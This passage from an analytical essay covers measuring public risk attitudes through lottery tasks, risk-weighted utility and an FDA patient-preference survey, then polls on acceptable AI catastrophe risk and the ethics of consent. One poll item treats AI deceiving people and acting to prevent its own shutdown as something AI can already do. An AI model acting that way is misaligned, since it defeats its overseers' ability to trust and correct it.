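|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person, who looks only at the average payoff, makes four safe choices and then switches to B. Even the most cautious person should choose B in the last row, where it pays $3.85 for certain. The number of safe choices measures caution, and Holt and Laury convert it into a range for γ, the curvature that Jones uses in his models. Four safe choices correspond to a γ between −0.15 and 0.15, and six to between 0.41 and 0.68. These figures can't be compared with Jones's values of 2 or 3, because Holt and Laury apply the curve to the prize alone and Jones applies it to everything a person consumes.

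At these stakes, about two-thirds of participants made more than four safe choices, and only 8% made fewer than four. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20. With these larger prizes, 56% of participants made more than four safe choices when the money was imaginary, and 81% did when it was real. To play for the larger real prizes, participants had to give up their first-round winnings, and all of them agreed to.

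Surveys about catastrophes have to use imaginary gambles. Holt and Laury's participants were about as cautious with large imaginary prizes as with a few real dollars, and became more cautious only when the large prizes were real. If the same holds for other gambles, surveys will tend to make people look more willing to take risks than they are.

### Separating value from caution

Two people with different preferences can give the same answers to this list. Suppose the first values money at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less, and maximizes expected utility. The second values every dollar equally but has the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². In row 6, the first person rates A at 1.35 and B at 1.30, and the second rates them at 1.74 and 1.45. Both therefore choose A in row 6 and switch to B in row 7, making six safe choices each.

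They could still disagree about a dangerous AI. In the earlier illustration, a launch would either extend everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 60 or kill everyone. If both people value each year of life equally, the first would accept up to a 33% chance of death and the second only 18%. Researchers could not detect this difference from the two people's answers about money.

Health economists meet the same difficulty with a method called the standard gamble. A patient imagines living with an illness and considers a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them at once. The researcher varies the chance of success until the patient finds it hard to choose. If that happens at 90%, the researcher gives life with the illness a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. This assumes that the patient maximizes expected utility. A patient with *r*(*p*) =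 *p*² values a 90% chance of full health at only 0.81, so life with the illness is also worth 0.81 to them. The researcher has overestimated how much the patient values life with the illness, because the patient was reluctant to gamble.

Buchak therefore excludes the standard gamble for measuring risk attitudes and describes a way to separate them from utilities. Imagine a man who does not know whether he has HIV. He can have a treatment now that will reduce the number of pills he must take each day if he has the virus, but will only give him flu-like symptoms if he does not. Suppose he would just barely risk two weeks of symptoms to go from six pills a day to three, and just barely risk the same to go from two to one. The symptoms and the chances are the same in both trades, so the two reductions must be worth the same to him, whatever his attitude to risk.

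With enough comparisons of this kind, a researcher can put all the outcomes on one scale of utility and then work out *r* from the size of the trades. Let *p* be the chance that the man does not have the virus, *G* the value of taking fewer pills and *L* the badness of the symptoms. Under REU, he is indifferent when *r*(*p*) × *G* = (1 − *r*(*p*)) × *L*, so *r*(*p*) = *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose he has an even chance of having the virus. If he will risk symptoms up to as bad as taking fewer pills is good, *r*(0.5) is 0.5 and he is risk-neutral. If he will risk symptoms only up to a third as bad, *r*(0.5) is 0.25, the same as for someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

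Buchak admits that this may be cumbersome, since people have to know their preferences about many gambles. A shorter method is to measure utilities without gambles. In a time trade-off, for example, patients state how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. If a patient answers 8.1 years in the time trade-off and 90% in the standard gamble, the two answers suggest that *r*(0.9) is 0.81. But a patient who cares less about distant years would give a misleading answer to the time trade-off, which would make the estimate of *r* wrong too.

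Buchak also advises researchers to use gambles about health, because people can be cautious about health and bold about money, or the reverse. People often choose differently between the same gambles when a researcher describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. For example, someone with HIV could regard a partial recovery as a gain compared with their present health or as a loss compared with their health before the infection. Buchak suggests showing participants both descriptions and asking which one they endorse.

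### Self-ratings and the risks people already take

A much quicker method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, has used a scale from 0 to 10. People find the question easy to answer, but no formula converts a rating of 7 into an acceptable chance of death. Researchers can use the ratings to tell whether one group is more willing to take risks than another, but not whether either group would accept a particular release.

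Economists who distrust what people say about risk often look at wages instead. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Together they receive $10 million for one expected death, so an economist would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. In practice, researchers compare pay across many jobs and try to remove the effects of education, experience and other differences between workers.

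Inferring attitudes to risk from wages draws on real decisions, but it works only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. A worker with few options may accept a dangerous job for little extra pay. Wages also measure the price of risks that workers agreed to take, so Saner leaves such risks out of his account of imposed risk.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how choice affects the level of risk people accept. He compared activities people choose, such as skiing and smoking, with activities whose risks individuals cannot easily avoid, such as generating electricity. For each, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in dollars. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

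If that figure were reliable, it would be a serious problem for inferring an acceptable level of AI risk from people's driving and smoking habits. But Starr measured which risks society had tolerated, and people may tolerate a danger because they have never heard of it or cannot stop it. His factor of 1,000 is better evidence that the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks matters than of how much it matters.

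Involuntary risks also tend to threaten many people at once, which can matter in its own right. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) compares dangers that give each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. In one, the risks are independent, and in another, either everyone dies or nobody does.

People who care only about their own survival would pay the same amount to remove either danger, so neither wages nor a standard gamble could distinguish the two dangers. Linnerooth-Buyer gives two reasons why someone might still mind the shared danger more. They might be especially averse to large numbers of deaths, or they might dislike having everybody's fate depend on a single chance event that nobody at risk can control. The distinction is useful for interpreting opposition to an AI release, since making a catastrophe smaller would address the first concern but not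 the second.

Researchers who ask about money directly can ask either what someone would pay to remove a risk or what compensation the person would demand to accept it. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that a person's wealth limits the first answer but not the second, and that the gap between them is likely to widen as the risk grows. A gap appears even with small lotteries. In an experiment Holt and Laury cite, people asked high prices for lotteries they owned, as though they enjoyed risk, and offered low prices for lotteries they did not own, as though they disliked it. A developer who wants to expose people to a new danger is in effect asking them to accept it, so the compensation question fits better, although some people will answer that no sum is enough.

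### How the FDA measured acceptable risk

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from the choices how much each difference matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored such an experiment on weight-loss devices and developed the survey with RTI, a research institute. The agency drew on the results in January 2015 when it approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve. RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* calls this the first FDA approval to consider evidence on patients' preferences.

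The survey needed substantial revision first. *Medical Device Decision Analysis* (Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber, 2012) describes interviews with nine obese people who tested a draft in which the devices differed in 11 features. Most of the early interviewees could not finish in the time available, and they used shortcuts that ignored important details. After the researchers removed three of the features, all the remaining interviewees finished.

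Gonzalez and colleagues found another problem, which they call recoding, harder to fix. When the draft described a device that would take off a certain amount of weight, nearly everyone assumed they would lose more, replacing the option on the page with one of their own. The researchers reworded the outcomes as averages for "people like you" and added questions about how much weight respondents expected to lose themselves. They did not think they could eliminate recoding, but the extra answers would let them adjust for it.

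A few of the nine would have accepted a higher risk of death than the highest in the draft because, they said, staying obese might kill them too. The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy is similarly in danger with or without the operation. A person's stated tolerance for risk may therefore depend on how dangerous they believe it is to do nothing.

In the final survey, the devices differed in weight loss and how long it lasted, risk of death, risk of hospital admission, duration of side effects, type of operation and dietary restrictions. The risk of death ranged from 0 to 5%, and the weight loss from 0 to 30% of body weight. MDIC reports that 710 people responded, 568 qualified and 540 gave usable answers. Each of them compared eight pairs of imaginary devices, drawn from one of 15 versions of the survey.

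To analyze such choices, researchers give each device a score *V*, which is the sum of the weights for its features. In the simplest model, the probability that someone chooses device A over device B is 1/(1 + exp(*V*_B − *V*_A)). This is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A's score is higher by 1. Researchers use a computer to find the weights that best fit the choices people made. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) uses a more elaborate model in which the weights can differ from person to person.

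The weights determine the maximum acceptable risk. Suppose an extra 10% of body weight lost adds 0.6 to a device's score and each percentage point of mortality risk subtracts 0.3. The extra weight loss then makes up for an increase in mortality risk of at most two percentage points, which is the maximum acceptable risk. The weights also determine the smallest weight loss that would make up for a given risk.

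The risk of death mattered most to respondents, followed by the amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasted and how long the side effects lasted. This order depends partly on the ranges used in the survey. If the highest risk of death had been 0.1%, weight loss might well have come first. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death from a device that reduced body weight by about 10% for five years.

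The Maestro's main trial had mixed results. The FDA's *Maestro Rechargeable System* reports that researchers randomly assigned 162 patients to the working device and 77 to a sham one. After a year, the treated group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the sham group 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was smaller than the 10-point margin the trial was designed to show. The trial also missed its targets for the share of patients who lost a fifth or a quarter of their excess weight. It did meet its safety target. Serious problems linked to the device occurred in 3.7% of the treated group, below the limit of 15%, and no patients died.

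A majority of the FDA's advisory panel nevertheless supported approval in June 2014, as The Hospitalist reported. The FDA cited the panel's recommendation, the trial and the survey as grounds for its decision. In the survey, some patients were willing to accept the risks of such an implant in return for the likely weight loss. The agency did not say how much each ground counted. Because the panel already favoured approval, the survey may not have changed the result.

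The survey and the trial are also only loosely comparable. The treated group lost 24.4% of their excess weight, or roughly 9.5% of their body weight given the patients' average body mass index of 40.9. That is close to the 10% that risk-tolerant respondents wanted, but the sham group lost about 6%, so the device itself accounts for only about three percentage points. The survey's figure was also for a loss lasting five years, while the trial's main measurement came after one year.

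The FDA could approve the device based on the preferences of a minority who were more willing to take risks, because cautious patients remained free to refuse it. MDIC notes that the agency's guidance allows approval for a subset of patients who would accept the risks, even if most would not. The agency also limits the role of preferences. *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) quotes a draft FDA guidance that rules out approving a device with unreasonable risks, and describes preference studies as an addition to evidence of safety and effectiveness, not a replacement for it.

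The FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices*, a discussion paper with a 2019 docket number, lists the Maestro as no longer in commercial distribution. The method is still in use, and companies now submit more preference studies to the agency than they used to. Submitting one remains voluntary under the FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which does not bind the agency. Regulators are also working on a common standard for medicines. Medmarc's *FDA Updates Patient Preference Guidance* (2026) reports that an international body published a draft in November 2025 and that the FDA proposed adopting it in February 2026.

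### Whether the methods agree

If everyone had a single, stable attitude to risk, the different methods would rank people in roughly the same order. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this in which 1,507 adults completed 39 measures. These included self-ratings, gambles for money, and questions about how often people did risky things, such as smoking. The self-ratings correlated only weakly with the gambles. But the self-ratings shared a common factor, which was related to the risks people took in real life and was highly stable in 109 people who repeated the measures six months later.

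Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, looked more closely at six of the gambling tasks in the same sample. People who were cautious in one task were often not cautious in another. This was true whether the researchers compared the amount of risk people took, their rank among the participants or the parameters of a fitted model. The researchers suggest that people may partly construct their preferences while answering, using a different strategy for each task.

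A later meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues combined 358 measures from more than half a million respondents. Self-ratings and reports of risky behaviour were more stable over time than choices between gambles, although stability varied with age and the kind of risk. Agreement between measures was low.

People can answer consistently within one task and still behave differently in the next. In Holt and Laury's first round, only 28 of the 212 participants ever switched back from the riskier option to the safer one, and in the last round only 14 did. The results are inconvenient for a planner, because lottery choices supply the numbers that a formula needs but are less stable than self-ratings, which supply no usable number.

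It also matters whether respondents are choosing for themselves or for others. MDIC uses "preference" only for choices people make for themselves and calls their choices for others "judgement". Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, which Thoma cites, found that people on average take slightly more risk for others than for themselves. Respondents give a judgement when asked whether society should accept a danger and a preference when asked about their own lives. A planner who follows Buchak's principle needs preferences, because an answer about what everyone should accept already includes the respondent's views about how to treat other people.

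### Catastrophes and tiny probabilities

We can infer very little about people's attitudes to large risks from their answers about small ones. If someone makes six safe choices out of ten on the original list, a square-root utility function fits all ten answers, but so does the function 1 − exp(−0.3*x*), where *x* is the prize in dollars. A coin toss for $1 million or nothing would be worth $250,000 to this person under the square-root function and $2.31 under the other, which differ by a factor of about 100,000.

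Holt and Laury discuss the worry that caution over a few dollars would imply absurd caution over large sums. They avoid this implication with a hybrid utility function that fits their results for prizes from several dollars to several hundred. No experiment can test whether the function holds when people could lose everything they have, let alone when the risk is human extinction. Wage data cannot be extrapolated to extreme risks either. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death will not accept $10 million for certain death, and as Linnerooth-Buyer observes, most people would refuse any sum.

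A separate problem is that lottery lists do not test very small probabilities. Holt and Laury's list moves in steps of 10%, so it does not measure *r* between 0.9 and 1. If someone's *r*(0.9) is 0.81, a researcher can infer only that *r*(0.999999) is between 0.81 and 1. The weight this person gives to a one-in-a-million catastrophe, 1 − *r*(0.999999), could therefore be anything from zero to 19%. The function *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives a weight of about two in a million, but simplicity is the only reason to choose it.

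Asking directly about tiny probabilities does not fully solve this, because people find them hard to use. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) let people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing, as though the loss could not happen, and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid describes hardly anyone. The FDA survey used grids to show the risk of death, and everyone interviewed about the draft correctly answered a test question about them. But it is easier to understand that five people in 1,000 die than to decide how much that risk matters. The final survey had at most five levels of mortality risk between 0 and 5%, so its estimate for a risk of 0.01% probably depends heavily on how the researchers interpolated between zero and the next level.

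### Choosing a method for a public decision

For a decision about releasing a technology, the least bad method is probably a discrete choice experiment about the release itself. Respondents would choose between releasing the technology, delaying it and refusing it, with the chance of catastrophe and the size of the benefits varying between questions. Researchers could then estimate the maximum chance of catastrophe that respondents would accept for a given benefit, without extrapolating from choices about a few dollars. The questions could also describe a danger that everyone would share and no individual could refuse, unlike the risks in wage data and ordinary medical gambles.

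The FDA's experience suggests how to improve such a survey. Respondents who think a developer's figures are too low will probably replace them with their own, as people in the obesity interviews did with weight loss, so researchers should also ask respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is and how dangerous they think it would be to refuse the technology. The risks on offer should range from so low that almost everyone would accept them to so high that almost everyone would reject them. Otherwise, researchers cannot find the limits of the most cautious and the boldest people.

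This method measures which gambles people would accept, but not why. If the planner wants the public's *r*, respondents also need to answer trade-off questions like Buchak's, about years of life rather than money. Many people would find these questions tiring, so it may be sensible to put them to a smaller group in long interviews. The planner should ask for the whole spread of answers as well as the average, because some rules for combining attitudes depend on how many people hold each one.

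## What surveys show about the AI risks the public will accept

Most pollsters ask people how worried they are about AI, or whether its development should slow down, without stating any odds. An Australian study, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), came closer to measuring acceptable risk because researchers told its 933 respondents how likely a catastrophe would be. Noetel (2026) summarizes the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* and uses them to argue for tighter regulation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

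### Stated odds in Australia

Half of the respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for advanced AI that would solve climate change and lengthen lives by 20 years. Eighty percent supported a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

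Noetel paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them, so readers can't tell whether people could answer "unsure" or what "catastrophe" meant. If "unsure" was an option, the half who would not accept the 1% risk may include some who had not made up their minds. A "catastrophe" could mean the end of humanity or a disaster that kills a small part of it.

If the other half would accept the bargain, the median respondent's limit for it is about 1%. That is half of Aaronson's Faust parameter and below every limit in the table from Jones's second model. A government that followed the majority would have no clear answer on this bargain. It also could not calculate an average limit, because the answers show how many people have limits below 1% but not how far below.

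Support for the ten-year delay is weaker evidence of caution, because even a risk-neutral person could prefer to wait. Suppose someone has 40 years left and a successful launch would add 20. Launching now, at a 5% risk of death, gives them 57 expected years. If they are sure to live through a ten-year wait, launching then at a 0.5% risk gives them almost 60. Launching now is better if the benefit is as large as Bostrom supposes. With 1,400 years at stake, launching now gives 1,330 expected years and waiting gives about 1,090, because more than a fifth of people would die during the wait.

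With a 50-year delay, someone with 40 years left would probably not live to see the launch, so they would be giving up 57 expected years for 40. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², launching now is still worth 54 years to them. People who support such a long delay are therefore probably not thinking mainly of their own lifespan, or they do not expect advanced AI to lengthen it.

If the aviation standard is a firm limit, it is hard to reconcile with the other answers. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is 150,000 times as high. If everyone answered both questions, at least 74% of respondents wanted aviation-level safety and also supported a plan that falls far short of it. Their answers may still be consistent, because a 0.5% risk is better than a 5% risk. But the 94% figure probably shows how safe people think AI should be, rather than the highest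 risk they would accept under any trade-off.

### Why half refused a 1% risk

An attitude to risk could in principle explain the refusals, but only if it were extreme. The following calculation illustrates this and is not an estimate of anyone's attitude. Suppose again that a respondent has 40 years left, that success would raise this to 60, and that a catastrophe would kill them at once. Let their risk function be *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, where *k* = 1 is risk-neutral and higher values are more cautious. With a 99% chance of success, they would value the bargain at 0.99^*k* × 60 years. This is less than the 40 years they already have only if *k* is above ln(1.5)/−ln(0.99), which is about 40.

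Hardly anyone can be that cautious. A person with *k* = 40 would rather have one more year of life for certain than a 90% chance of 60 more years. The most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6. Someone with that attitude would accept a 1% risk of death for little more than one extra year. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, each person's risk would be 0.1%, and a person would need a *k* above 400 to refuse.

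Some respondents may have refused because they did not value the benefits much. A risk-neutral person would refuse if the 20 extra years and the end of climate change were together worth less than about five months of ordinary life, but it is hard to believe that half the population would value them so little. There is some evidence that people are lukewarm about very long lives, though the Australian bargain offered 20 years, not immortality. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, in which 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Only 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death with superhuman AI, and 22% called that a bad reason.

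Concern for humanity's survival is a more plausible explanation. Caring about other living people is not enough, because they would gain the extra 20 years too. Suppose a respondent also values humanity's future as much as *H* years of their own life, and thinks a catastrophe would end it. If they are risk-neutral, they refuse when 0.99 × (60 + *H*) is less than 40 + *H*, which means *H* is above 1,940. Such a person would give up their remaining 40 years to remove a 2% chance of extinction. That is a strong commitment, but many parents would probably make it. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an *H* of about 950 is enough.

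Respondents may also have doubted the 1% figure and substituted their own, as people in the obesity interviews did with weight loss. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The table shows how cautious a respondent must be to refuse the bargain, for each chance of death they might have in mind.

| Chance of death the respondent has in mind | Smallest *k* at which they refuse | Weight of the worse half of outcomes relative to the better half |
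|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | Over a trillion times |
| 5% | 7.9 | About 240 times |
| 10% | 3.8 | 13 times |
| 15% | 2.5 | 4.6 times |
| 33% | 1 | Equal |

Someone who privately replaces a 1% risk with a 15% risk can refuse it while holding an attitude to risk that Buchak would call reasonable. Many people do seem to believe the risk is well above 1%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 17% of Americans called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and another 20% called the risk significant.

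People can also accept the bargain because they don't believe the risk is real. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 23% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Someone with this view might accept a 1% risk because they think the real figure is zero, so their answer wouldn't show how much danger they would tolerate.

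Finally, some people may have objected to the question itself because they think that nobody should trade human survival for other benefits, or that nobody has the right to offer that trade. They would presumably give the same answer if the probability were 0.1%, so researchers could identify them by varying the probability in a survey.

Researchers could separate some of the other explanations by asking the same people whether they would have an operation that carried a 1% risk of death and gave them 20 extra years of life if it succeeded. If many would have the operation but refuse the AI, their reason cannot be caution about their own deaths. It could still be concern for humanity or distrust of developers, but pure risk aversion is already the least likely explanation given the arithmetic.

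### Polls that leave out the odds

Recent American polls show wide support for slowing AI down, but support for stopping it depends heavily on the alternatives the question offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published the headline results of a September and October 2025 Bryson Gillette poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reported that 64% of adults either opposed ever building superhuman AI or wanted developers to hold off until it was "proven safe" and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

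Before answering, respondents read that supporters of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, but not how likely either was. The 64% also includes the 30% of adults who, Bryson Gillette found, wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, so better evidence of safety might satisfy only the other 34%. "Proven safe" is ambiguous too, because one person may take it to mean no risk and another a risk of one in a million.

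*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how wording affects survey results. The institute designed the survey and recruited 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 from online panels that anyone can join. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, one of which was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A pollster could therefore report support for a ban as about three-fifths or about one-fifth of voters, depending on the alternative offered.

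In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This sounds much like the ban that only 21% chose over standards. The standards would have required companies to prevent AI from escaping human control, so voters may have thought standards would protect them as well as a ban would, with fewer drawbacks. Agreeing with a single statement is also easier than choosing between two policies, because it doesn't require giving anything up.

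Politico's September 2026 poll, conducted online by the firm Public First, asked 2,064 adults to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, gave people four options for the pace of development. In that poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated".

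| Poll | Choice offered | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| The Express Tribune on the Politico poll, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks or continue for the benefits | 48% |
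| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |

The polls had different samples and dates, so wording may not be the only reason their results vary. But the two results from June came from the same survey. People seem to prefer a middle course when a pollster offers one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

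Questions about the speed of AI development give steadier results, but they measure acceptable risk even less well. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC of 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling. In late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. Someone who says "too fast" might be worried about extinction or equally about losing a job.

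### Beliefs, values and trust

People who fear a catastrophe do not always support a pause. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw such a risk and did not choose the pause. They may accept the risk, or they may doubt that a pause would work. The poll does not show which reason applies, and only the first is an attitude to risk.

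Many objections to AI are about the people who would control it rather than the chance that it escapes human control. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of human extinction. Proof that a system would always obey its owners would not answer the objection about concentrated power, and might strengthen it.

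Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But Quinnipiac did not specify how long the delay would be or how much safer the standards would make AI, so we cannot tell from the answers how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

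Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the score partly measures whether someone already believes AI is dangerous. That makes the link with concern less surprising and weakens the case for giving more weight to high scorers as better informed about AI.

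People who reported advanced or expert knowledge had quite different views from people with high scores. Of those who reported such knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. A regulator who wanted to consult informed citizens would get different advice depending on whether it chose them by score or by self-reported knowledge.

Survey results by age also pose a puzzle for arguments based on self-interest, such as Bostrom's claim that an earlier launch is better for old people. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may not expect AI to extend their lives. But Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over.

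### How stable the answers are

Some opinions have changed noticeably within two years. The Future of Life Institute cites a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. By September 2026, 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March of that year. The institute also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. YouGov and Quinnipiac worded their questions differently, so that rise is probably smaller than it looks.

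A change in public opinion is not necessarily a reason to ignore that opinion. Quinnipiac's September poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, and people should take new evidence into account. But planners cannot tell from polls without stated odds whether people now think AI is more dangerous or have become less willing to accept the same danger. The same limitation applies to the 89 people at the Harvard event. Their median estimate of the danger rose, but their limit on acceptable risk may not have changed.

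The way AI is described also affects how much people worry about it. In experiments reported by Neuroscience News, researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Reading about future catastrophes made people more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation, which still worried them more. So a survey that opens with a description of extinction will probably find more fear of extinction, even if people's priorities stay much the same.

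Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction often fail to mobilize people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. They aim to improve campaigning, but the same obstacles could distort surveys. For example, someone who avoids thinking about death may reject a gamble with human survival without considering the odds.

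Answers also depend on whether people are thinking about themselves or about society. The polling firm Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 Australians by text message in October 2025 and found that 61% thought AI created more problems than it solved for them personally. People were more negative when the question was not about them personally. In Victoria, for example, 56% gave a negative answer to the personal question, eight points fewer than for the other version. A planner who follows Buchak's principle needs answers to the personal question.

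### What the surveys leave unmeasured

None of these surveys measures the public's risk function *r*. The Australian survey measures the share of people who refuse a 1% risk for a particular benefit, which is one point on a possible curve. It doesn't show whether those who refused would accept a smaller risk or none at all.

AI could affect everyone, but these surveys sampled only Americans and Australians, who make up less than 5% of the world's population and are much richer than most other people. By Jones's reasoning, a limit based on their answers could be too strict for many others. But poorer people may also expect to receive less of the benefit, and we can't work out what risks they would accept without asking them.

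The surveys do not measure consent either. An Australian respondent who called a 1% risk acceptable was judging a hypothetical trade-off in which the odds and benefits were guaranteed. No developer can guarantee them, and the respondent did not give any developer permission to go ahead.

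## What consent requires when a technology affects everyone

The best-developed account of permission comes from medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before an operation and a researcher needs a volunteer's before an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this requirement became dominant during the 20th century, replacing an ethos of trust in the doctor's judgement. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

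In medicine, consent is valid only if the doctor discloses the risks and the alternatives and the patient understands them. The patient must also decide without coercion or manipulation and be free to refuse or to withdraw later. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines the proposal to use the same principle to legitimize the risks of new technologies.

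### Bystanders instead of patients

A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has gone wrong, but the developer of a new kind of AI has no such record to disclose. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* raises the same problem for climate engineering, such as spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, where scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects. This uncertainty does not rule out consent altogether, since volunteers in the first human trial of a drug also accept unknown dangers. A developer could at least publish its test results and admit what it does not know.

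It is harder to ensure that people understand what they are consenting to. A doctor can check what a patient has understood and explain again, but nobody can do this for billions of people, many of whom have never used the technology.

Better communication would not make consent voluntary or let people refuse, because nobody can opt out of a dangerous release. Wong makes the same point about some forms of climate engineering. The developer may not be able to withdraw the system either, if people have already downloaded copies of it.

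### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

The question of consent arises only if people have something to consent to. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether we have a right not to be put at risk, in addition to our right not to be harmed. If we have no such right, it is unclear why the physicists who ran the Trinity test needed anyone's permission to risk igniting the atmosphere, since it did not ignite.

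Someone who thinks that only harm wrongs people can still call the physicists reckless, as we might call a drunk driver reckless even if he gets home without hitting anyone. But consent releases someone from a duty owed to the person who consents. If the driver wronged nobody in particular, nobody could have released him from such a duty. On this view, asking the public might be wise or polite, but its consent would not by itself make the risk permissible.

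The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them, because it reduces their autonomy by closing off otherwise safe options. Someone who hides traps on several forest paths takes those paths away from a walker, even if the walker never sets foot on one. The argument fits a dangerous AI release quite well, since the release would leave everyone on Earth without a safe option. It fits less well if the risk is tiny. Lighting a gas stove puts the neighbours at some risk, but nobody thinks they should have a say each time. Häggström similarly concedes that he would not object if the taxi made a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him.

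A more plausible claim, which Wong reports as a common view, is therefore that imposing a significant risk without consent is wrong unless something else justifies it. The alternative, that only actual harm gives people a complaint, has an odd result for extinction, because nobody would have a complaint before the launch and nobody would be alive to make one after the extinction.

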